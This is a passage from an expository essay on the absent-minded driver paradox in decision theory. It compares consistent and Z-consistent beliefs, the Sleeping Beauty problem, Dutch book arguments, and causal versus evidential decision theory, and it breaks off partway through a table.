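For any *a*, this is greatest when *b* is 0 or 1. With *b* = 0 it is 3*a*(1 − *a*), which never exceeds ¾. With *b* = 1 it is *a*², which reaches 1 when *a* = 1. So he should always play L, which guarantees him 1.

When he arrives at the first information set, he gives each visit probability ½, because his plan takes him through it twice. If he switches to playing R at both information sets, he gets 0 if this is his first visit and 3 if it is his second, for an average of 1.5. He therefore wants to abandon a plan that was the best of all possible plans, even though neither the plan nor the switch involves randomizing.

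### Four premises that cannot all hold

Piccione and Rubinstein describe the paradox as a conflict between two ways of reasoning, one on which the driver should keep to his plan and one on which he should maximise his expected payoff where he is. The second leads to a different choice only with further assumptions, so it is clearer to list four premises.

1. If a player has chosen an optimal plan, and has since had no new information and no change of taste, he should keep to it.
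2. Whenever he comes to move, he should maximise his expected payoff given his beliefs.
3. His beliefs about where he is should fit the plan he has been following.
4. When he chooses *p* at an intersection, his choice also governs any intersection still to come.

In the bar, the driver's only optimal plan is to continue with probability 2/3. By premise 1, he should still do so at an intersection. By premise 3, he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first intersection. By premise 4, the expression with α correctly measures the value of each *p*, and by premise 2 he should maximise it. He should therefore continue with probability 1/3, which contradicts the 2/3 required by premise 1.

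People often abandon their plans, usually without violating premise 1. A motorist who hears of an accident ahead, for example, has new information. Changes of taste are less obvious, and Strotz (1955) gave the classic account of them in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Suppose how much a man cares about drinking champagne next September 26 depends partly on how far off the date is. As the date approaches, it can gain weight relative to later dates, and he may spend money he had meant to save. Strotz showed that such a person will keep to his plans only if he discounts the future at a constant rate, because otherwise his preferences change as time passes.

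Nothing like this happens to the driver. Home is worth 4, the motel 1 and the disastrous area 0, both in the bar and on the road. He also doesn't seem to learn anything, since he knew that he would reach an intersection. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* puts this a little differently, saying that the driver does get the information that his circumstances have changed, but that he expected the change all along. The paper concludes that he has no real reason to abandon his strategy.

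The driver's probabilities can change even if he has learned nothing new. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) imagine a passenger in a car that exits with probability ½ at each of two identical intersections. The passenger cannot control the car or tell the intersections apart. Before the trip, the passenger gives the car a ¼ chance of passing both. At an intersection, the passenger raises this to ⅓, because the car may already have passed one. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both therefore has an expected loss of $5 before the trip and an expected gain of $3⅓ at an intersection.

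The passenger has no plan to regret, though. Buying a ticket at every intersection is a good policy, worth $5 on average, and the passenger could have chosen it before setting off. Likewise, the driver can consistently value his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. The paradox arises only because a different plan seems even better once he is on the road.

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest one reason to give up Premise 2, though doing so looks hard. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, a person is uncertain about states of the world that do not depend on what he does. "I am at the second intersection" is not such a state, because whether the driver gets there depends on what he does at the first intersection, where he decides by the same reasoning.

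*Imperfect-Recall Games* proposes, more specifically, that a forgetful player should judge each action by its effect on the payoff expected before the game began, even though he can no longer control the whole plan. Yudkowsky reports a similar view among supporters of logical decision theory, who hold that an agent should take into account that two runs of the same reasoning give the same answer. These supporters compute 2/3 at the intersection, just as they would in the bar, and find it strange that the reasonable choice could differ from the best policy.

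The driver could also keep to 2/3 by dropping premise 3 and believing that he is certainly at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find this belief unreasonable because his own plan takes him to the second intersection with probability 2/3.

That leaves premise 4. Aumann, Hart and Perry reject it in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and deny that there is a paradox at all. With perfect recall, nobody needs to state the premise, and Battigalli (1997) explains why in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*. If a player with perfect recall can improve on his plan partway through, he can do it by changing one action now, along with what he will do at information sets he reaches only because of that change. When he reaches them, he will remember having changed course. But the driver might have reached the second intersection under the old plan too, and he will remember nothing when he gets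 there.

*Modeling Limited Memory*, a chapter from a book by Rubinstein, includes an exercise in which premise 4 is plainly true. An employer gives the absent-minded driver instructions and falls asleep in the car. At each intersection, the employer wakes with a small probability ε and can change the instructions, but doesn't know which intersection it is. The employer wakes at most once.

If ε is tiny, the revision formula gives the right answer. The employer who wakes knows that the driver has followed the original instructions so far and that nobody will change the new ones. The employer should cut the probability of continuing from about 2/3 to about 1/3, and would have approved of this before the trip. Premise 1 allows the change because the employer was not certain to wake, so waking provides new information.

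Piccione and Rubinstein give the driver himself that kind of control in another variant. At each intersection he runs a program that computes the rational lottery between exiting and continuing. He then types Y to carry out its answer, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some stated probability from then on. Suppose the original program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, his expected payoff is 9/5 from typing N and 8/5 from typing Y.

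So he types N. But he gets the same offer at the first intersection every night, and if he accepts it there he averages 1 instead of 4/3. The employer gains by revising because the original instructions have nearly always governed the first intersection. The driver would gain for the same reason, but only if he revised at the second intersection and never at the first. He would never want to replace a program that exits with probability 5/9, whatever probability the offer states, and this is the only such program. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to find another test that this program fails.

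## What the driver should believe at an intersection

The driver's probability of 0.6 for being at the first intersection came from counting all the visits he makes in 300 nights on his best plan. He could instead pick one of those nights at random, and then pick one of that night's visits at random. On 100 of the nights he leaves at the first exit and makes one visit, and on the other 200 he makes two. This method gives the first intersection a probability of ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = 2/3.

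Both numbers are consistent with the plan, so premise 3 doesn't determine which one he should use. Piccione and Rubinstein turn each way of counting into a rule.

### Counting visits and counting nights

They call a player's beliefs consistent if the probability he gives to each point of an information set is the long-run share of his visits that happen there. To compute it, take the probability that his plan reaches the point and divide by the sum of these probabilities over the whole information set. For a driver who continues with probability *p*, this gives the first intersection the same probability as in the search for a stable plan,

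1/(1 + *p*).

This looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the similarity is only in the notation. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, which can't be more than 1, while the divisor here is 1 + *p*, the average number of intersections the driver reaches in a night.

Z-consistent beliefs start from complete paths through the tree, which Piccione and Rubinstein label *Z*. Each path that crosses the information set gets its probability under the plan, and the visits on that path share this probability equally. (If some paths miss the information set, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1.) The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, after one visit. All his other trips have two visits, so he should give the first intersection

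(1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = 1 − *p*/2.

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection, his consistent belief that he is at the first one is 2/3 and his Z-consistent belief is 3/4. Under his best plan, these beliefs are 3/5 and 2/3. The two rules differ only because of absentmindedness, and both reduce to Bayes' rule if no path crosses an information set twice.

Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 5 removes the driver's decisions and leaves only the question of belief. Chance picks L or R with equal probability. The player reaches his information set once after L, and twice after R because his plan is to continue the first time. Over many plays, he visits the three points in the set equally often, so when he finds himself there, his consistent belief that chance picked L is 1/3. His Z-consistent belief in L is 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the two visits after R.

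One can also reach 1/3 by using Bayes' rule on moments in time. If each move takes one unit of time, the player can start by treating four moments as equally likely: time 1 after L, time 2 after L, time 1 after R and time 2 after R. At his information set he can rule out time 2 after L, because the game is already over by then, which leaves the other three moments with probability 1/3 each. Someone who prefers 1/2 can reject the equal starting probabilities, though, and Piccione and Rubinstein find both rules reasonable. They use consistent beliefs in their paper but say they have no firm view about which definition is right.

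### Sleeping Beauty

Example 5 became much better known as a story about a sleeper. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) popularized the version in which researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2 and thirders 1/3. Elga, a thirder, credits the name to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

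Elga argues that if Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would feel exactly alike to her. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they only need the result on Tuesday. So if Beauty learned that it was Monday, the toss of a fair coin could still be ahead, and she should give heads a probability of 1/2. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally likely, with probability 1/3 each.

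A halfer with Z-consistent beliefs has to reject the second step. She gives 1/2 to Monday with heads and 1/4 to Monday with tails, so if she learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Likewise, if the driver is told that he is at the first intersection and is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to exit, Z-consistent beliefs require him to expect to exit with probability 2/3. This is hard to accept, and some halfers, called double halfers, avoid it by keeping Beauty's probability for heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs a general form of double halving with evidential decision theory, and a general form of thirding with causal decision theory.

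Halfers mainly argue that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes, because she was sure she would wake, so her probability of heads should stay at 1/2. Elga agrees that waking doesn't rule out any way the world might be. But before the experiment, the time had no bearing on the coin. Now she would give heads a probability of 1/2 if it were Monday and 0 if it were Tuesday. Her overall probability is a weighted average of the two, so it must be below 1/2.

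The principle that beliefs shouldn't shift predictably without news also fails in cases where both rules agree. Aumann and colleagues give an example, without absentmindedness, in which a passenger's probability of ending up at C is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2. The same numbers arise if there are three equally likely routes. Route A passes a church, route B passes a mill, and route C passes the church and later the mill, by which time the passenger has forgotten the church. He can rule out only B at the church and only A at the mill. Either way, the two remaining routes are equally likely, so his probability for C rises from 1/3 to 1/2, as he could have predicted before setting off. No route passes the same landmark twice, so a Z-consistent passenger's probability changes by the same amount.

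Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, trace the continuing dispute to a single parameter in Beauty's prior probabilities and argue that the driver's problem supports Elga. Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, argues that the answer depends on whether rationality includes rules about how today's beliefs must follow from yesterday's. Schwarz finds halfing the most plausible answer if there are such rules, and thirding follows if there aren't.

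### Bets at every visit

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a player with Z-consistent beliefs is open to "a sort of 'money pump'". Suppose the player in Example 5 is offered a bet each time he reaches his information set. He gains $1.10 if chance picked L and loses $1 if it picked R. He thinks L has probability 1/2, so he values the bet at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = 5 cents and accepts. But after R he reaches the information set twice and accepts both times, so he gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents. A player with consistent beliefs values the same bet at ⅓ × 1.10 − ⅔ × 1 = −30 cents and refuses it.

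The Z-consistent player still wins half the time, but one more bet can make his loss certain. Before chance moves, we offer him a bet in which he receives $1.60 if chance picks R and pays $1.50 if it picks L. He accepts, because he expects to gain 5 cents on average. He now loses 40 cents whether chance picks L or R. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book when each bet is acceptable when offered but together they guarantee a loss.

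Z-consistent beliefs can also make a player turn down good bets. Aumann and colleagues' forgetful passenger gains $5 on average by buying a $30 ticket at every intersection, each paying $100 if the car passes both:

- half the time he has one ticket and no prize, and loses $30,
- a quarter of the time he has two tickets and no prize, and loses $60,
- a quarter of the time he has two tickets and two prizes, and gains $140.

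A passenger with consistent beliefs buys a ticket. If his beliefs are Z-consistent, he still assigns probability 1/4 on the road to the car passing both intersections, so he values a ticket at $25 and never buys one.

Consistent beliefs do better here because each additional visit to an intersection adds another bet. Aumann and colleagues use this to support their probabilities. A passenger who buys a $33⅓ ticket at every intersection breaks even, but when he is at an intersection, that price looks fair to him only if he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first one.

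A halfer can reply that the player in Example 5 has miscounted his stakes. If he accepts now, he will accept on the other visit too, so he stands to lose $2 after R. The bet is then worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −45 cents, and he refuses. By the same reasoning, the Z-consistent passenger values buying at $5 and buys. Frank Arntzenius made this reply on behalf of halfers, as did Kai Draper and Joel Pust, and Conitzer (2015) discusses it in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*. The reply relies on evidential decision theory, which lets a person treat what he does now as evidence of what he does elsewhere. Conitzer constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential decision theorists accept a Dutch book whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument also assumes that an act can be evidence about decisions made with different but "symmetric"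 information.

Halfers who judge each bet separately may still have a defence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) reworks a calculation by the philosopher Briggs for a bet offered at every waking. Suppose the bet pays Beauty $11 on heads and costs her $9 at each waking on tails, and she expects to accept at any other waking. As a halfer, she values accepting now at ½ × 11 − ½ × 18 = −$3.50 and refusing now at −½ × 9 = −$4.50. She therefore accepts, but she can see that the whole game is a losing one and that accepting only reduces her expected loss by a dollar. The paper describes such a game as close to a deception and suggests that this may weaken Christopher Hitchcock's well-known Dutch book argument against halfers.

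This halfer loses even though she foresees the loss, and a thirder in her place would not lose. Conitzer (2017) generalises this result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* In additive games, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected payout, as calculated before the game, and a halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe, because in other games people can act strangely for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The money pump shows that Z-consistent beliefs are a bad guide to repeated bets if one judges each bet on its own, so someone who rejects that way of judging bets can keep the beliefs.

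### What the journey is worth on the road

Suppose somebody offers the driver 4/3 to give up his journey. In the bar, he thinks this is a fair price for his best plan. At an intersection, he turns the offer down because consistent beliefs make the plan worth 8/5 to him.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, reply that the value of a game to someone in the middle of it is not well defined under absentmindedness unless one adds assumptions. In the bar, the driver multiplies each ending's payoff by its probability. On the road, he is also uncertain where he is, so he has to give a probability to each combination of an ending and a place on the way to it. He can let the visits on each path share its probability, or he can count the path's full probability at every visit and scale the results to add to 1. For a driver on his best plan, the two methods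 give these probabilities for the endings:

| Ending | Payoff | Visits | Shared among visits | Counted at every visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0 | 1 | 3/9 | 3/15 |
| Home | 4 | 2 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 2 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

With shared probabilities, the endings are as likely as they were in the bar, so the expected payoff is still 4/3. Counting every visit in full gives 8/5, the average payoff over visits. This is higher because nights that end at home or at the motel count twice, while disastrous nights count once. The extra 4/15 is not a real gain from reaching an intersection, and Grove and Halpern conclude that the assumptions behind the higher figure also remove the apparent paradox.

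Their argument compares the value of one fixed plan at two times, and Piccione and Rubinstein point out in their reply that it is meant to do only that. The driver may still want to change the plan.

### How far the plan depends on the rule

The driver still wants to change his plan if his beliefs are Z-consistent. He then assigns probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first intersection. By the revision formula, he should continue with probability 5/12 instead of 1/3, which is still well below the 2/3 he planned. The stable plan is to continue with probability 1/2, compared with 4/9 under consistent beliefs. With that plan, he assigns probability 3/4 to being at the first intersection, and the formula returns 1/2. The plan is worth 1.25 when evaluated in the bar, which is better than the 1.19 from the other stable plan but still less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

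If the driver doesn't use a coin, the choice of rule makes no difference. A driver who plans always to continue reaches both intersections every night, so either rule gives each one a probability of 1/2, and he still wants to exit. The same is true of Example 4, where the player's best plan always takes him through his information set twice.

In a separate paper, Joseph Halpern proposed a kind of time consistency under which a driver who reviews his strategy is certain that he is at the first intersection, so he would keep his original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein see one rationale for this certainty. If the driver wants to change his plan, he may infer that this is his first chance to do so, since he would have changed it at any earlier one. But a driver who reviews his plan and is happy with it has no such reason to rule out the second intersection.

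Piccione and Rubinstein had said that the paradox survives under either rule, but Schwarz gave the 2008 draft on the driver the subtitle "no paradox for halfers". They disagree about how likely the driver should think he is to continue if he is at the first intersection. When Piccione and Rubinstein's driver uses a Z-consistent belief in the revision formula, he still assumes that he will continue from there with the probability he has chosen. His best plan is then worth 14/9 to him on the road. Schwarz's halfer uses the shared probabilities throughout. In the table, the first exit has probability 3/9. Home and the motel together have 6/9, half of which belongs to the first intersection. So if he is at the first intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to exit or continue, even though his lottery has him continue two times in three.

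With that correction, and if he uses the same lottery at both intersections, his expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*², as it was in the bar, so his best plan is still to continue with probability 2/3. This avoids the paradox, but only because he distrusts a lottery whose odds he knows, just as the halfer on Monday distrusts a fair coin. That seems hard to justify when he could keep his plan by questioning another premise. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, later found four different solutions to the driver's problem, one for each combination of halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory.

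### Whether an intersection can be a state

Both rules let the driver assign a probability to "I am at the second intersection", which is not a proper state in Savage's theory because whether it is true depends on what he does. When he revises his plan, he holds his 0.6 fixed while comparing values of *p*, even though his chance of reaching the second intersection depends on the *p* he used at the first. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can hold the chance of rain fixed because taking the umbrella doesn't affect it.

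Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, add that from the perspective of the driver at the bar, being at the first intersection and being at the second aren't mutually exclusive, because he can only reach the second through the first. This is why the probabilities of reaching them add up to more than 1. They offer two ways to fix the problem.

One approach has the driver think about his own absentmindedness. Before he leaves, he considers four possibilities: he will be absentminded at neither exit, only at the first, only at the second, or at both. If he is absentminded at an exit, he drives past it whatever he had planned and forgets it. Always continuing is then worth 1. Planning to leave is worth 4 if he is absentminded only at the first exit, 1 if he is absentminded at both, and 0 otherwise. His choice does not affect which possibility holds, as Savage requires.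 When he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absentminded at both. This never changes which option is better, because both options lead to the motel in the case he has ruled out. The conflict between planning and acting disappears, but this is a reformulation of the problem, as Milano and Perea acknowledge. The original driver was fully alert at each intersection and forgot it only afterwards.

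Their other proposal keeps the original story. They combine the three endings with two times, one for each exit, and split the probability of each ending equally between the times. This gives six possibilities that do exclude one another. When the driver comes to an exit, he can rule out only the possibility that it is the later time and he is already on the road to the disastrous area. Ordinary Bayesian updating then gives the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + *p*), the same as his consistent belief.

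Milano and Perea don't hold this number fixed while the driver chooses. It changes with every *p* he considers, so his expected payoff is

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*).

This is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which differs from both the 2/3 chosen at the bar and the 1/3 given by the revision formula. They accept the gap between 0.53 and 2/3. On their view, the driver gets real news when he sees an exit, since he learns that he is not already on the wrong road, so changing his plan is not inconsistent. But a driver who follows their advice every night averages about 1.28 instead of 1.33. The formula calculates his average payoff per visit to an exit, which again counts the better nights twice, although he receives only one payoff a night.

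Milano and Perea also defend their solution with bets. Suppose the driver can bet in the bar, and again at every exit he reaches, on whether he will avoid the disastrous area. On nights when he avoids it, he reaches two exits, so he makes the roadside bet twice. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from a guaranteed loss only if his odds on avoiding the area are twice as high on the road as in the bar, for example 2 to 1 on the road if they were even in the bar. Bayesian updating on their six possibilities also doubles the odds.

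The theorem supports consistent beliefs, but it doesn't single out 0.53. A driver who sticks to 2/3 has odds of 2 to 1 in the bar, and he is also safe if he moves to 4 to 1 on the road. The proof also has him judge each roadside bet on its own, on the ground that he has no immediate control over what he does at the other exit. But in the calculation that leads to 0.53, his choice of *p* applies at both exits.

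## What the driver can decide at an intersection

When the driver revised his plan on the road, he chose one probability both for the intersection in front of him and for any intersection still to come. Aumann and colleagues argue that he can choose only for the intersection in front of him. They agree that he has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they find no inconsistency once his choice is limited in this way.

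### Choosing one action

Their argument rests on two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. At an intersection, the driver can determine what he does there, but not what he does at the other one, "where he isn't". He also knows that he would go through the same reasoning at the other intersection.

The driver must therefore take his behaviour at the other intersection as given, much as he would take another motorist's. Let *q* be the probability with which he expects to continue there. His consistent belief that he is at the first intersection is 1/(1 + *q*). Exiting now gives him 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth

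4*q*/(1 + *q*).

If he continues from the first intersection, he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q* at the second. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

(4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*).

When *q* is below 2/3, continuing is worth more than exiting, so he should continue for certain. But he would reason the same way at the other intersection, which would make *q* equal to 1. When *q* is above 2/3, exiting is worth more, and the same reasoning would make *q* equal to 0. He is willing to do here what he expects to do at the other intersection only when *q* = 2/3, the probability of continuing that he chose in the bar.

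With that plan, he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Because the two are equal, he gains nothing by changing only what he does now. The switch to *p* = 1/3 was worth 9/5 only because he assumed that he would use the new probability again at the second intersection.

He doesn't lose anything either, so the calculation gives him no reason to use a lottery with these odds. In a discussion of *The Absent-Minded Variations*, a forum post on the same problem, one participant objects that a driver who always picks the best action will never randomise. The reply is that the condition works like a Nash equilibrium. It is a test of a plan the driver already expects to follow, and it requires only that no action the plan might use is worse than another available action.

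Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan that passes this check modified multiself consistent. The multiself approach, which they take from Strotz, treats a person as a team of selves, one for each information set. If a single self controls both intersections, the driver's only stable plan is to exit with probability 5/9. The modified approach assigns a separate "twin-self" to each visit, and each twin-self assumes that the other will follow the plan regardless of what it does now.

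The check works only with consistent beliefs. On the same plan, a driver with Z-consistent beliefs assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he wants to continue for certain. The plan he would be willing to follow is to continue with probability about 0.74. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth 1.316, slightly less than the best plan's 1.333.

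### Why an optimal plan always passes

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan is modified multiself consistent. If a plan is not modified multiself consistent, then at some information set the player would gain by replacing an action *a*, which the plan sometimes uses, with another action *a*′ on this visit only. Let *d* be his expected gain.

Now suppose the player changes the plan itself, moving a small probability ε from *a* to *a*′ at that information set. If he visits the set *N* times per game on average, he will make this replacement about ε*N* times per game. Each replacement gains him *d* on average, because consistent beliefs weight each point by how often he visits it. So the new plan is better by about ε*Nd*. In some games he will make the replacement twice, and the gains may not simply add, but the probability of this is proportional to ε², which is negligible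 for small ε. For a small enough ε, the new plan therefore beats the old one, which can't have been optimal.

At an intersection, continuing is worth (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*) more to the driver than exiting. He visits 1 + *q* intersections per trip on average. Multiplying the two gives 4 − 6*q*, the slope of the expected payoff he calculates in the bar, 4*q* − 3*q*². The calculations in the bar and on the road agree because the number of visits cancels, which happens only if he uses consistent beliefs.

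The theorem also resolves the problem in Example 4, where the player planned always to play L but was tempted to switch to R at both of his information sets. If he plays R only at the current move, he gets 0 on his first visit. He also gets 0 on his second, because he will then follow his plan and play L at the last move, so he keeps to L.

If the driver can't randomise, neither of his two plans passes the modified test, even though always continuing is the better one. The proof fails here because he can't move a small probability from one action to another. Piccione and Rubinstein think that the paradox appears "in full strength" in this case, so in their view the modified test doesn't resolve its strongest version.

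The proof also assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This assumption fails for a driver who would recognise the first intersection but, at the second, could not tell which one he had reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, studies variants that drop the assumption and constructs one in which an optimal plan fails the test. Board also shows that, without the assumption, an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

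### Plans that pass without being optimal

A plan can pass the test and still be a poor one. In an example from Aumann and colleagues, the road has three identical exits, worth 7, 0 and 22 in that order, and driving past all of them is worth 2. A driver who continues with probability *p* expects

7(1 − *p*) + 22*p*²(1 − *p*) + 2*p*³ = 7 − 7*p* + 22*p*² − 20*p*³.

The slope is −7 + 44*p* − 60*p*², which is zero at *p* = 7/30 and *p* = 1/2. At either value, exiting and continuing are equally good for a driver at an intersection, so both plans pass. Always exiting also passes. A driver with that plan knows he is at the first exit. Leaving there gives him 7, while continuing would take him to the second exit, where he would leave with 0.

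| Probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Average value over visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

A small change in either direction would improve the middle plan, but the test still accepts it because it checks only the slope.

Always exiting is the best plan, but a driver who compares the three plans by their value on the road will prefer *p* = 1/2. Aumann and colleagues reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate on a plan only at the planning stage, not at an intersection. If he planned to exit everywhere, he must be at the first intersection, and from there *p* = 1/2 is worth 6.5 even if he could make himself follow it. Its value on the road, 7.14, is higher only because that calculation counts the longer trips more than once.

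Wei Dai (2009), in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks what the calculation on the road is for if the planning stage has to select the plan. The driver could remember the plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed, recommends the same thing, because it tells the agent to pick the policy that looks best from before the start and follow it whatever he later learns. Dai finds the modified test more complicated than this, too lenient toward inferior plans, and useless to a driver without a coin.

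One commenter replied that Aumann and colleagues had considered and dismissed the idea that choosing for oneself also means choosing for every identical mind. Dai answered that they dismissed it while criticising Piccione and Rubinstein's revision, not the proposal to recompute the plan. Another commenter thought recomputing settled the matter, because the probability of being at the first intersection depends on how the driver decides and so can't help him decide. Dai was less satisfied, because updateless decision theory finds the right plan without using the driver's belief about where he is. Dai wanted an account of what that belief is for.

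The same discussion covered whether planning ahead still works when the driver gets some information on the road. Suppose there is a sign at each intersection. With probability 0.2 both signs are correct, with probability 0.4 both read "first", and with probability 0.4 both read "second". If he trusts the signs completely, he gets home with probability 0.2 and reaches the motel with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. Ignoring the signs is worth 1.33, the same as having none. The best plan is worth 1.42 and sets a separate probability of continuing for each sign, 8/9 when he sees "first" and 4/9 when he sees "second".

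Dai's advice is simpler to follow, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. But Aumann and colleagues asked whether a driver who does maximise at the intersection will find a reason to break his plan, and he won't if he controls only his present action.

### Other limits on the driver's control

Itzhak Gilboa removes the planning stage. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first intersection, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If the other agent continues with probability *q*, an agent can raise his expected payoff by continuing more often when *q* is below 2/3 and less often when *q* is above 2/3. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each therefore continues with probability 2/3.

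The two agents have a better option, though. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get 0 or 4 with equal probability, depending on who goes first. Their average of 2 is more than any plan gives the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein use this equilibrium to argue that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone would think of the journey as a game between two selves, each equally likely to go first.

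Joseph Halpern lets the driver replan only on his first visit. He also proposes a richer model that represents what a player knows about the strategy he is using. Piccione and Rubinstein welcome the attempt because an information set doesn't show whether the driver remembers his plan.

Battigalli gives the player more control than Aumann and colleagues do, but less than Piccione and Rubinstein do. A player who reconsiders his plan may change his present action. He may also change his action at information sets that he could not have reached under the old plan, because when he arrives there he will know that something has changed. He must expect to follow the old plan everywhere else. Battigalli calls a plan constrained time consistent if the player never has reason to make such changes.

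This matters most in Example 2, where the player planned to stop if chance picked left but, once he saw left, wanted to go on and choose L. Battigalli argues that he can't count on choosing L, because his later self will see nothing unusual, assume that he followed the plan, infer that chance picked right, and choose R. Going on after left therefore gives him 0, so he should stop as planned.

Every optimal plan passes Battigalli's test, but so do some suboptimal ones. For example, suppose the player plans to go on only after left and to choose L at the end. This plan has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, and no single departure from it raises that payoff, but the best plan has an expected payoff of 2.5.

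Piccione and Rubinstein accept this account for a team whose members can't communicate, but point out that a person may be able to pass on an order without the reason for it. Their example is an officer in the field who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire. Likewise, someone might forget a detailed report but remember what he decided to do about it.

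Barton Lipman describes the approach in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks now is the one he will follow both at this intersection and at any later one. This leads back to the 5/9 solution. Lipman objects to the idea that there is one true way to model what a forgetful agent perceives. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he and Ken Binmore both offer arguments that a strategy other than the best plan is reasonable. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who wrote *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, sides with the original plan.

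A commenter on Dai's post reports a further solution, by the economist Uzi Segal. If the driver continues from the first intersection, he will soon be at an intersection again, just as uncertain as he is now. Segal therefore values that outcome at whatever the present situation is worth. Calling this value *V*, and writing α for the probability of being at the first intersection,

*V* = α*qV* + (1 − α)(4 − 3*q*).

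With the consistent belief α = 1/(1 + *q*), this simplifies to *V* = 4*q* − 3*q*², the same expression as in the bar, so the best *q* is again 2/3. But the driver knows that if he is at the first intersection, the next will be the second. Under his best plan, arriving there is worth 2, whereas Segal's equation uses 4/3 for that value. The equation therefore gives the right plan but leaves out something the driver can work out.

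Most of these proposals support the same plan but differ on why the driver should keep it. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as support for their claim that the game tree leaves something out. They do not object to the assumption that he controls only his present action, only to Aumann and colleagues presenting it as the sole correct reading. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a later intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what mysterious process convinces the driver that changing his mind now is a single event and is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later.

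The objection has some force, because Aumann and colleagues say that the same reasoning occurs at both intersections. Their two observations are compatible only if the driver uses this fact to work out which plans are stable and then ignores it when he considers departing from one. Players in a symmetric game reason this way. For a single person it is a substantive assumption, and it is most natural if different people act at the two intersections. John Isbell described the forgetful player in this way in 1957, as an organisation of many agents who share the same interests.

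### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Philosophers already knew the two sides of this disagreement as causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what his act causes, so the driver holds his behaviour at the other intersection fixed. Under evidential decision theory, if he changes his lottery now, he should expect to use the new one wherever he faces the same choice, including at an intersection he may already have passed.

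Causal and evidential decision theory each support good plans if paired with the right beliefs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* credits several authors with recently clarifying this, including the philosopher Briggs in 2010 and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022. Evidential decision theory is paired with double halving, and causal decision theory with thirding, which for the driver means consistent beliefs. The causal pairing gives the test that Aumann and colleagues defend.

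A variation on Sleeping Beauty, adapted from Conitzer, shows why the pairing matters. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and at each waking she chooses Left or Right. Left pays only after heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking after tails. The table gives the values of Left and Right, in that order, first when Left pays 5 and then when it pays 3.

| How Beauty evaluates | Left pays 5 | Left pays 3 |
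|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 5/2, 2: Left | 3/2, 2: Right |
| Causal, thirder | 5/3, 4/3: Left | 1, 4/3: Right |
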